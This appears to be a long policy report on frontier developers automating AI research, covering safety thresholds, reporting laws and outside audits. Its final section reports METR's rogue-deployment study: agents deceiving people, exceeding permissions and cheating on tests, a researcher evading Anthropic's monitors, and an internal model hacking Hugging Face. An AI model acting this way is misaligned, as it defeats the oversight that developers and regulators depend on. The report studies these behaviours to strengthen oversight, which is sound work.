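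Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. If it has built or will soon build a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Clear evidence about a rival's unreleased models will be rare, since outsiders see little of what happens inside a developer. Anthropic is therefore not bound to delay when it is uncertain about competitors, or when the race is close and the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

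Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is right. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made its original commitments, advocated the change because he considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

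In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic breaking its old promises because people had relied on them. He argues that this makes it harder for developers and governments to trust one another enough to coordinate, though he credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. In a later post, he describes the new policy as a plan of action that the company can change at any time. He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not follow its own industry recommendations while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-government has largely failed.

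Anthropic's argument is strongest for dangers that any developer could create, such as a widely available model that helps people build weapons. It is weaker for internal use, because if Anthropic's agents might sabotage its research or break out of its systems, pausing would directly reduce that danger even if OpenAI carried on. Anthropic would still have to weigh this benefit against the risk that a less careful rival gets ahead.

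The loss of trust also matters more when companies' promises depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company may loosen its rules when a rival does, one careless release could weaken the rules at all of them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points to the commitments that apply regardless of what competitors do, including protections against chemical and biological weapons. For automated research, though, the commitment that applies regardless is to pursue the goals in Anthropic's roadmap, which the company can revise.

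### Thresholds as deadlines

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses thresholds differently, as deadlines for having safeguards ready. The paper reports on a two-day workshop, convened by the Safe AI Forum, with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. It describes its two thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Clymer and colleagues expect most of the necessary safety practices to take more than two years to prepare.

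| | AI automates most internal research | AI can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Giving up AI agents would cost the company more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers | AI could improve itself or other AI within about a year, with little computing power or human help, until it could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions |
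| **Indicators** | Code that agents write on their own; ability to do tasks that take people weeks; staff views of how helpful agents are | The same indicators, plus the pace of algorithmic progress, uplift in controlled trials and scores on tests of dangerous capabilities |
| **Measures** | Staff understand how the company trains, tests and assures the safety of its models; tools detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Rapid disclosure of potentially catastrophic risks to the home government; security that stops people and AI systems from stealing critical software |

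The layoff comparison implies a threshold uplift of 2 if half the staff produce half the output, because losing them would then hurt as much as losing AI that had doubled everyone's output. The threshold would be lower if the company laid off its least productive people. Anthropic is past the threshold according to the March staff poll (about 4) and Kwa's central estimate (about 2.5), but not according to Rush's more sceptical reading of the code data (1.6).

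If Anthropic has crossed the threshold, its staff should by now thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it builds its models. Clymer and colleagues add that staff should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. None of their suggested indicators measures understanding, so a company could track all of them and still cross the threshold before its staff have that understanding.

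The definition of rapid improvement is much harder to apply. It allows for only "little" computing power, meaning less than 100 times what leading developers use for training (a generous allowance), and "little" human help, meaning no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues do not propose a specific metric, because they doubt that anyone can reliably forecast whether AI will keep improving or level off over more than a year. They also accept that AI may never cross this threshold.

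### When tests stop ruling things out

Capability tests first worked as triggers because models failed them. Any AI that could replace a research team should be able to do a much simpler job, such as reproducing a published result from its code and data, so a company can rule out the harder capability if a model fails the simpler test. The company learns much less from a pass, because many models that can reproduce a result still cannot run a research programme. A saturated test therefore cannot show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

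METR's time horizons show that a threshold can be too high for current tests to measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The model had clearly crossed a threshold of 8 hours, but nobody could tell from these tests whether it had crossed one of 40 hours.

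Clymer and colleagues projected in 2025 that agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubled every four months, it would have passed 40 hours in about August, but the test could not confirm this because its ceiling was 16 hours. Longer tests require a lot of skilled work. Timing three people on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours (3 × 50 × 40). At the same rate of progress, agents would reach a 160-hour ceiling only about 13 months after reaching the 16-hour one.

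Anthropic's training-code task has no fixed maximum score. Its models went from about a threefold speed-up to about 52-fold in eleven months, doubling roughly every 2.7 months, so a trigger set at the fourfold speed-up achieved by a skilled person would have fired long before the end of that period. The 52-fold result was 13 times the human one, yet Anthropic did not think its models had taken over research judgement. The score is better suited to triggering a narrower action, such as stricter review when agents change training code.

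By February 2026, the tests were so inconclusive that Anthropic had to rely on judgement to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a lower threshold in its policy. Earlier versions of the policy described this threshold as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The company decided that the model had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise avoids much of the dispute, because showing that a model is better than its predecessor is easier than showing that it can replace a junior researcher.

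Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for entry-level research. A model can therefore take over a lot of junior work without reaching the AI-research threshold, which requires it to replace the entire research staff or double progress. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, which would trigger less demanding actions, may be sensible.

For the remaining threshold, a company has to combine staff surveys, records of real work, measurements of progress and forecasts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If assessors wrote down, before training finished, what evidence would convince them that a model had crossed the threshold, these two decision-makers would be less able to fit their standards to the answer they wanted. Each assessor could also separately estimate the probability that the model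 had crossed it. If five assessors answered 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, the median would be 30%, but the board should also learn that two of the five thought the model had probably crossed the threshold.

### How early the warning must come

If a company needs months to respond, it has to act well before an indicator reaches its limit. For an indicator that grows at a steady rate:

warning level = limit ÷ 2^(time needed ÷ doubling time)

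Suppose a company wants new controls in place before its agents can complete 40-hour tasks. The agents' time horizon doubles every 4 months, and the controls take 6 months to build. The horizon will double one and a half times during those 6 months, so the warning threshold must be about 14 hours (40 ÷ 2^(6/4) ≈ 14). If the measured horizon also takes 3 months to reach the people who decide, the company needs 9 months in all, and the threshold must be about 8 hours (40 ÷ 2^(9/4) ≈ 8).

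Both warning levels are within the range METR can measure, but the 40-hour limit is not. A test can therefore be useful for warnings even when it cannot detect the limit itself.

Infrequent testing adds further delay. If the company measures only every three months, the horizon could pass the warning level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Allowing for this delay brings the time needed to 12 months and the warning level to 5 hours. Google DeepMind's framework similarly includes an "alert threshold", which is meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

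The doubling time is the part of the calculation most likely to be wrong. If a company sets the warning at 8 hours but the horizon starts doubling every 3 months, the horizon reaches 40 hours in about 7 months. After the 3-month reporting delay, only 4 months remain for work that takes 6. If growth slows to a doubling every 8 months, the same warning comes about 10 months earlier than necessary. AI that speeds up research makes a late warning more likely, so a company should recalculate the warning level whenever it has a new reading.

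Anthropic's earlier policy had a different kind of margin, in which tests were supposed to allow for a further sixfold scale-up of its models. But the company reported in October 2024 that it could not predict confidently what such a scale-up would bring. This kind of margin also lasts for less time as progress accelerates. A sixfold gain takes about 10 months in Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, but only 5 at double the pace. In the same October update, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late.

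Some indicators may have to trigger a warning while their values still look trivial. If Anthropic had wanted six months to prepare for Claude leading 26% of its research work, it would have had to start when the share was below 1%. When an indicator can rise this quickly, it is better to prepare by a fixed date, or before giving agents a new permission, than to wait for the percentage to rise.

### False alarms and missed ones

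A threshold is incomplete unless the company also states how certain it must be that the threshold has been crossed. For example, METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had to act when the best estimate reached 2, it would not have to do anything yet. If it had to act whenever 2 could not be ruled out, it would have to act immediately, even if the best estimate were somewhat lower. If it had to act only when the whole interval was above 2, that would take a much faster pace or much better data.

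The right degree of certainty depends on what each mistake costs. Acting is worthwhile when:

probability of crossing > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed one)

If a missed alarm is nine times as bad as a false one, the company should act once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it has crossed the threshold. If they are equally bad, it should act only when the chance is above 50%. Extra logging disrupts little work, so a small probability justifies it, while a halt to training needs stronger evidence or a much worse danger. If one threshold triggered both, logging would start too late or training would be halted too often.

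A company can reduce false alarms by requiring two high readings in a row. If random error causes a false alarm in 10% of readings, and the errors are independent, two false alarms in a row happen only 1% of the time. But with monthly readings, the company has to wait a month for the second one, which in the earlier example lowers the warning level from about 8.4 hours to 7.1. Errors are also often not independent. If the same flawed survey produces both readings, the second adds delay but not much certainty.

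Staff can also satisfy a rule without reducing the risk. If a review is due when agents complete 20% of tasks alone, managers can stay at 19% by having someone click "approve" on enough tasks. Measuring the quality of approvals as well as their number would expose this. A company could also keep a few people whose knowledge was hard to replace, and so claim almost indefinitely that AI had not replaced its entire research staff. Anthropic's alternative test, a doubling of progress, makes this tactic less useful.

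The company can also change the policy itself. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It publishes a record of the changes, many of which made the policy clearer or added checks. But it is hard to compare a trend with a threshold that changes every few months. After any change, the company should report its latest figures against both the old and new wording for at least a year.

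One of those changes clarified a threshold that Version 3.0 had described as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The distinction mattered because Anthropic was far over the threshold judging by its March staff poll on productivity, but still below it judging by how fast its models were improving.

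The policy also uses the loose terms "plausible" and "substantially": it must be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially" due to automation. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration would surely qualify, but the policy doesn't specify whether 30% would. Worked examples of cases just above and below the threshold would clarify it more than another definition would.

### Safety cases before training continues

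OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. With an ordinary threshold, training goes on until someone shows that the model has crossed it, so the developer can continue when the evidence is inconclusive, for example because a test is saturated. Under the proposal, the developer would have to stop unless it could show that continuing was acceptably safe, and if a test were saturated it would need other evidence.

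This suits the current state of the tests, but it makes false alarms more expensive. If a 20-day review left computing power worth $5 million a day idle, it would cost $100 million. The developer could avoid most of that cost by submitting its case during training, with a decision due before a fixed later point in the run. Reviewers would then have to judge a model that was still changing, and they would need the right to stop the run if they found a serious problem early.

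How well the requirement works would also depend on who accepts the argument. If the company's own executives approve it, they face the same commercial pressure as before, though they have to put their reasons in writing. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Those third parties would need to understand the training process and see the internal evidence.

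Even a strict rule for training runs would miss some of the risk from internal use. A company can finish training a model safely and then, over the following months, let it launch experiments, change production code and approve the work of other agents. These permissions give the model more opportunities to do damage even if its weights stay the same, so the company would need to renew the safety case with each major new permission as well as each training run.

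## What must be reported, and to whom

A developer's own policy may require it to act when it crosses one of the policy's thresholds, but seldom requires it to tell a government. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some reporting on internal use, and Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. The California, New York and EU laws let developers choose most of what they measure. None of them requires a developer to report how much of its research AI does, how much AI speeds up that research, or how much of AI's output people check.

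### California and New York

California's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* impose very similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Both define it as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

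The main duties apply to large frontier developers. In New York, these are companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for these frameworks. Because New York can fine a company that does not follow its own framework, companies have a reason to promise little.

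The developer must also publish a transparency report on each new model, but only once it makes the model available to a third party. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. The New York office has to agree to any schedule other than the quarterly one.

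These summaries could contain very little. Companies must summarise "any assessment", so a company that assesses itself rarely or superficially has little to send. Both states require only summaries, not the test results, methods or logs behind them.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents and state whether each one involved internal use. California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours. New York's period starts when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred, so a developer that takes months to find an incident in its logs can still report it on time. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

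The definition of an incident also excludes a lot. In New York it covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

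A report from the think tank Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face. An attack like this injures nobody and falls far short of a catastrophe. It would have to be reported only if the model had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The laws are therefore likely to miss many of the incidents that would be most useful as warnings.

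New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers in full, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The requirement to register with the state every two years may matter more, because officials will at least know which companies to watch. California has no such register, but it protects whistleblowers who work on critical safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

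### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can comply. The Code binds only companies that sign it, but others must still show that they comply with the Act.

The Code comes closest to requiring companies to report on research automation. Signatories must assess a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. They must protect against insider threats, and against models that sabotage the company's work or copy themselves outside the company. They must also tell the European AI Office how a model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They only have to describe this use, so a company could write "staff use the model widely for coding" without giving a figure.

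Timing is a bigger problem. Kwon and Casper note that this description is part of a detailed report due when a company places the model on the market. For a model that never leaves the company, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework. However, the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it, and covers serious cybersecurity breaches. A signatory might therefore have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face under Europe's rules but not under California's.

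| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| **Internal use** | Confidential summary, usually quarterly | Confidential summary, usually quarterly | Description of the model's use, due at market release and after material changes |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
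| **Required figure on research automation** | None | None | None |

It is also unclear whether the Act covers internal use at all, and *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". A company whose staff in Europe use its own agent would seem to fit. But the duties on systemic risk apply to models rather than systems, and the Act covers models only when a provider places them on the market. To apply those duties to internal use, Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal agents would meet that test, because a model needs tools and connections before it can do useful work. However, recitals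 only help to interpret a law's articles, so Recital 97 is weaker support than an article would be.

The case against coverage relies on two exceptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(6) excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, and a developer could argue that this includes an agent that only runs AI experiments. Kwon and Casper reply that Article 2(8) stops applying once staff put an agent to work, and that Article 2(6) is meant for systems such as models built to study safety, not agents that help to develop a commercial product.

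Their reading is the more natural one for an agent that writes production code every day. It is less certain to hold for an agent that only tests hypotheses, some of which end up in a product. Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may also not apply to internal use outside the EU, which would exclude much of what American developers do. Pistillo also examines a provision that covers systems whose output is used in the EU. A regulator might argue that a model sold in Europe is partly the output of the agents that built it, but that would be a very broad reading of the text.

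### Laws designed around release

Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to the laws' basis in product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product and then sells it, and that the danger comes from customers using it. An internal agent can go from experiment to everyday tool without anything resembling a release. California and New York address this by referring to "extensive" internal use, but neither defines the term. It could refer to the number of staff who use a model, the hours it runs, or how far the company relies on its results. The invented laboratory, where AI does most of the writing in 80% of tasks but completes only 10% without intervention, could argue that its use is extensive or that it is not.

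Internal models also change continuously. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. Each change may be too small to require a new report, and the company decides which changes are large enough. If each day's work made an agent 0.5% more productive, it would be 57% more productive after 90 days (1.005^90 ≈ 1.57).

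Their last concern is that regulators often need information before they can use their power to demand it. Under a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, officials could request a developer's code, training data and model weights. However, they would first have to know that the developer had a model worth examining, and nothing would alert them to one used only internally. The bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to people outside the company, so the ban would not apply to an internal model.

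### When a change calls for a new report

Delaney and colleagues propose a reporting procedure that would satisfy all three sets of rules and go beyond them in places. The developer asks three questions about each internal system:

1. **Is it riskier than anything the developer has released?** It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or be the product of a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If not, the developer owes only whatever basic reports the law requires.
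2. **Has the previous safety case failed?** It has if the system's means, motive or opportunity to cause harm has grown, or if a serious incident has come as a surprise. The developer then sends an update within 14 days, which covers everything if the case has largely failed and only the changed parts if it has partly failed.
3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the developer sends a routine one, which may closely resemble the last.

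Suppose the invented laboratory reported on its best internal model on 1 March. On 10 April it gives staff an upgraded version, which solves 55% of software tasks in the laboratory's own code, up from 40%. The laboratory's best public model solves 30% of the same tasks. The laboratory also lets the upgraded version start training jobs costing up to $50,000 without approval.

The upgraded model is more capable than the public one, so the answer to the first question is yes. The March safety case argued that the model could do little damage because a person approved every training job. The laboratory has since dropped that rule and the model has become more capable, so the case has largely failed and a full update is due by 24 April. The laboratory should also repeat its tests for hidden aims, since further training may have changed the model's behaviour. If it had kept the approval rule, a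 shorter update on the model's new abilities would have been enough. If the only change had been a bug fix in one of the model's tools, the laboratory could have waited for the routine report on 1 June.

Under quarterly reporting alone, the regulator might not learn of the upgrade until 1 June, 52 days after staff began using it. Anthropic staff received Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. If the 14 days had run from that date, a report would have been due on 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. The model's entire six weeks of unannounced use could have fallen between two quarterly reports.

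The procedure has weaknesses. A company may already have used a risky system for two weeks by the time it reports, and the company itself answers all three questions. The examples under the first question also leave out increases in a model's access. A released model that gains control of the training cluster is more dangerous than the version customers use, even though its abilities, safeguards and training are the same. Delaney and colleagues include such increases in their definition of internal use, so the examples should too.

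### Who should see which figures

Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers of disclosure, with detailed and sensitive information for the government and more general reporting for the public. Chan and colleagues raise a third option for governments, which is to pool figures across the industry.

Figures on the overall state of automation are the best candidates for publication. They include the share of research at each automation level, staff surveys, the gap between internal and public models, and incident counts with the monitors' estimated catch rate. A competitor would learn from them that a company relies heavily on agents, but not how to build better ones. Fist and colleagues argue that the public interest in how companies automate their research outweighs commercial concerns. They add that leading developers in the United States and China probably already know most of the general technical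 metrics, so publishing those would not change who is ahead. Their argument is persuasive for general trends but much less so for a new training method, and they accept that some breakthroughs should stay secret.

Other figures are more useful to rivals or attackers. A detailed breakdown of computing power, for example, can reveal a company's next big project. It belongs in a confidential report, along with full permission lists and the details of insider safeguards. Delaney and colleagues also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read the published information, and that a description of what a monitor misses could help an agent evade the monitor.

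Pooling suits figures that are sensitive for one company but informative about the industry, such as numbers of researchers or spending on agents. It works poorly with few companies, because if only two contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. An average can also hide the most important case. If AI completes 5%, 10% and 75% of the work at three companies without intervention, the average is only 30%. A regulator could instead publish the range, or the number of companies above a chosen level, and follow up privately with the company at 75%.

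Compulsory reporting has drawbacks. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop who had worked in government said that developers already shared information with agencies informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could give company lawyers more control over what staff share, and could fix a list of metrics that soon becomes outdated. New York's law may also discourage companies from publishing voluntary figures. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and although it protects reasonable statements made in good faith, a cautious company might still publish nothing. But informal sharing depends on goodwill, and a company can stop it when the news is bad. A short list of compulsory figures that the regulator can revise each year would reduce the problems with both approaches.

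### What companies disclose when asked

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, tested voluntary disclosure by asking developers about their rules for internal AI use. Its table covers OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though not every company answered every question.

Three companies said when outside safety tests took place. One had completed them before broad internal use and another only afterwards. The third had completed those for scheming, awareness of being tested and cyberattack skills beforehand, but not all the others. One company had no formal requirements for testing before broad internal use, and another required the same testing effort as for a public release. OpenAI cited the extra safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires at the Critical level, which it said none of its models had reached.

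The institute also listed specific safeguards for companies to tick. Two companies restricted access to helpful-only models to staff with a research need, and for a limited time. One of the two also logged all internal use and kept the records for at least 30 days. No company ticked the options for analysing every internal interaction or for live monitoring of suspicious outputs. OpenAI referred to its previous answer, and another company wrote that its approach was "nuanced" and depended on the product and type of harm.

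These answers are out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since described much more extensive monitoring. They are still useful as evidence about voluntary surveys. Fixed options made some differences between companies easy to see, but any company could avoid the options by writing a general answer, and nobody verified the ones that companies selected.

### Proposals for new rules

Fist and colleagues made 23 recommendations in August 2026, a month after more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had called for the ability to control the pace of automated AI research. They want companies to publish five kinds of information:

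- general AI capabilities and how they improve
- AI's ability to do research tasks
- how far each company has automated its own research
- how it manages the risks, and any incidents
- the written principles it trains its models to follow

Fist and colleagues would make only the last two compulsory. For the rest, they hope companies will return to their earlier openness, citing OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-3 in 2020. But companies had fewer commercial reasons for secrecy then, and they report that companies now disclose this information in a limited way or not at all. If the public interest is as strong as they argue, it also supports requiring at least a confidential report to the government.

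They describe three bills then before Congress that would extend reporting on internal use. The FRONTIER Act resembles the state laws and would require confidential summaries for the Department of Commerce and incident reports within 72 hours. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers that are not necessarily illegal. The AI Incident Reporting Act is the most closely tied to research automation, because it would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted" had shown it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. That condition could exclude most of the agents in use today, which do research when people prompt them to.

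Fist and colleagues also want the government to be able to understand the information it receives. They propose giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside the companies. Officials who work alongside researchers could notice things that are missing from a quarterly summary.

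## How outsiders can check the figures

Developers produce nearly all the published figures on their internal use of AI, and most readers have to take them on trust. Verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether a figure is true. A figure reported in good faith can still be badly wrong, and the company may not find the mistake until someone else checks, as happened with OpenAI's claim about how much of its coding traffic it monitored.

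### Four ways a figure can be wrong

| Problem | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False data | Managers relabel agents' work as their staff's | Tamper-evident logs, staff interviews, protected reporting channels |
| Selective scope | The figure covers only the best-monitored platform | Comparison with computing bills and payroll |
| Changed definition | Work that someone approved with one click stops counting as AI's | Rating the same old records again with each new method |
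| Honest error | A model mistakes close direction for light supervision | Re-rating a random sample, or a staff survey run by an outsider |

In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a short code calculated from its contents and the code of the entry before it. Changing an entry therefore changes every later code. If the company sends an outsider the latest code each evening, it cannot rewrite the log without the outsider finding a mismatch. But the codes reveal only later changes, so they would not expose an entry that was false from the start.

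An auditor can use bills and payroll to find gaps in what a figure covers. If a company reports 40 million hours of agent work in a month and its computing bills imply 50 million, the auditor knows that about a fifth is missing and can ask where it ran. If an index uses the records of 900 researchers and the company pays 1,200, the index leaves out a quarter of them. Bills from a cloud supplier are especially useful because the developer does not write them. A developer that owns its data centres has no such bills, but it still has electricity bills.

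The auditor can detect a changed definition by keeping 300 old records and rescoring them whenever the company revises its method. If 1% of February's records were rated AL4 under the old method and 4% are under the new one, the new method defines AL4 more loosely, since the February work is the same.

An outsider running a staff survey should choose respondents from the payroll, ask the same questions each time and give the company only the totals. Researchers who would otherwise play down AI's part in their work to protect their reputations may then answer more frankly. Their answers can still be wrong, since developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed.

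Interviews can turn up things that nobody recorded, but only if staff feel safe talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right, a dispute like this can discourage staff from raising important concerns. A company could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, what staff may tell the auditors, and by letting staff report concerns without going through a manager.

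### Re-rating a random sample

Anthropic's index put 26% of its research work at AL4 or above in August 2026, based on ratings by its own Claude models. If all items of work have equal weight, an auditor who suspects that this figure is too low could pick 300 items at random from the other 74% and have people rate them again without seeing Claude's ratings.

If none of the 300 sampled items belongs at AL4 or above, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the lower-rated items are misrated. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no misratings only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Since 1% of 74% is 0.74 percentage points, the index should be no higher than about 26.7%.

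If 15 of the 300 belong higher, the estimated error rate is 5%. That adds 3.7 points (5% of 74%) and raises the index to about 29.7%. Allowing for chance, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%, which puts the index between about 28% and 32%.

This sample can only raise the index, because Claude rated all the work in it below AL4. An auditor who suspects exaggeration also has to sample the 26% of work that Claude rated at AL4 or above. If a tenth of that work should have been rated below AL4, the index falls by 2.6 points. With errors in both directions, the index would be 27.1%, close to the published figure even though Claude had misrated 6.3% of all the work. The auditor should therefore report the errors in each direction as well as the corrected total.

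People also disagree about where AL3 ends and AL4 begins, so two people should rate each item separately. If they disagree with each other on 5% of 300 items, 15 disagreements with Claude may show only that the boundary is vague. Two ratings of each item, at 20 minutes per rating, would take 200 hours, which a frontier developer could easily staff.

Simple random sampling also relies on the index giving every item equal weight. If the index weighted items by hours, one very large project might account for 5% of the research, but a sample of 300 from 7,400 items would have only a 4% chance of including it. The auditor should then make each item's chance of selection proportional to its hours.

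The limit of about 1% applies only to work that could have appeared in the sample. If the company has 1,000 recorded items, 260 of them at AL4, and another 100 items left no record, the true AL4 share depends on who did the unrecorded work. It is 33% if agents did all of it alone (360 out of 1,100) and 24% if people did all of it (260 out of 1,100). Re-rating all 1,000 records perfectly would not narrow that range. The auditor needs the bills and payroll to find out that work is missing from the records, and interviews to learn what kind of work it was.

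### METR's study of agents inside four companies

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, a much broader check. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment" inside the company that built them, meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR, says METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages about all four.

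METR examined means, motive and opportunity, the same three factors that Delaney and colleagues use. To assess means, it combined the companies' accounts of how they used agents with results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do.

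Wiblin (2026), in a video about the study, describes one test of stealth. METR's David Rein, who tested Anthropic's monitors from inside, collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around them. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling the two groups apart. With only 32 strategies, a model that guessed would usually get 11 to 21 right, so the test could miss a modest ability to distinguish them. The result still suggests that the models could not reliably recognise a good plan, let alone invent one.

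To assess motive, METR looked at publicly reported incidents, incidents that companies had disclosed to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Wiblin cites one difficult programming task on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. But METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The most likely motive for a rogue deployment in mid-2026 was therefore mundane. For example, an agent that runs out of computing power before finishing its task could take more without permission.

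The evidence on opportunity was mixed. Monitors varied in quality, although they had caught many cases of harmful behaviour. Rein got past some of Anthropic's monitors, but nobody monitored his notes, an advantage an AI agent would not have. METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his planning. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors.

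This reassurance depends partly on information that METR could not fully test, including companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained models to make their reasoning look legible. The word "intentionally" matters because Anthropic accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. Wiblin drops the "plausibly" and says the models have the means, motive and opportunity.

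Both reassuring findings depend on the assumption that the company is already looking for the problem. In July, OpenAI did not work out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. The agents were taking part in an authorised test, so this was not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but it shows how late an investigation can start.

Only Anthropic let a METR researcher test its monitors from inside the company, so the findings on the other three companies' monitoring depend more on what those companies told METR. Participants could also approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to METR's explanation, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The findings will go out of date quickly because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Wiblin reports that METR designed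 the method for use every six months. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8-fold between one study and the next (2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8).

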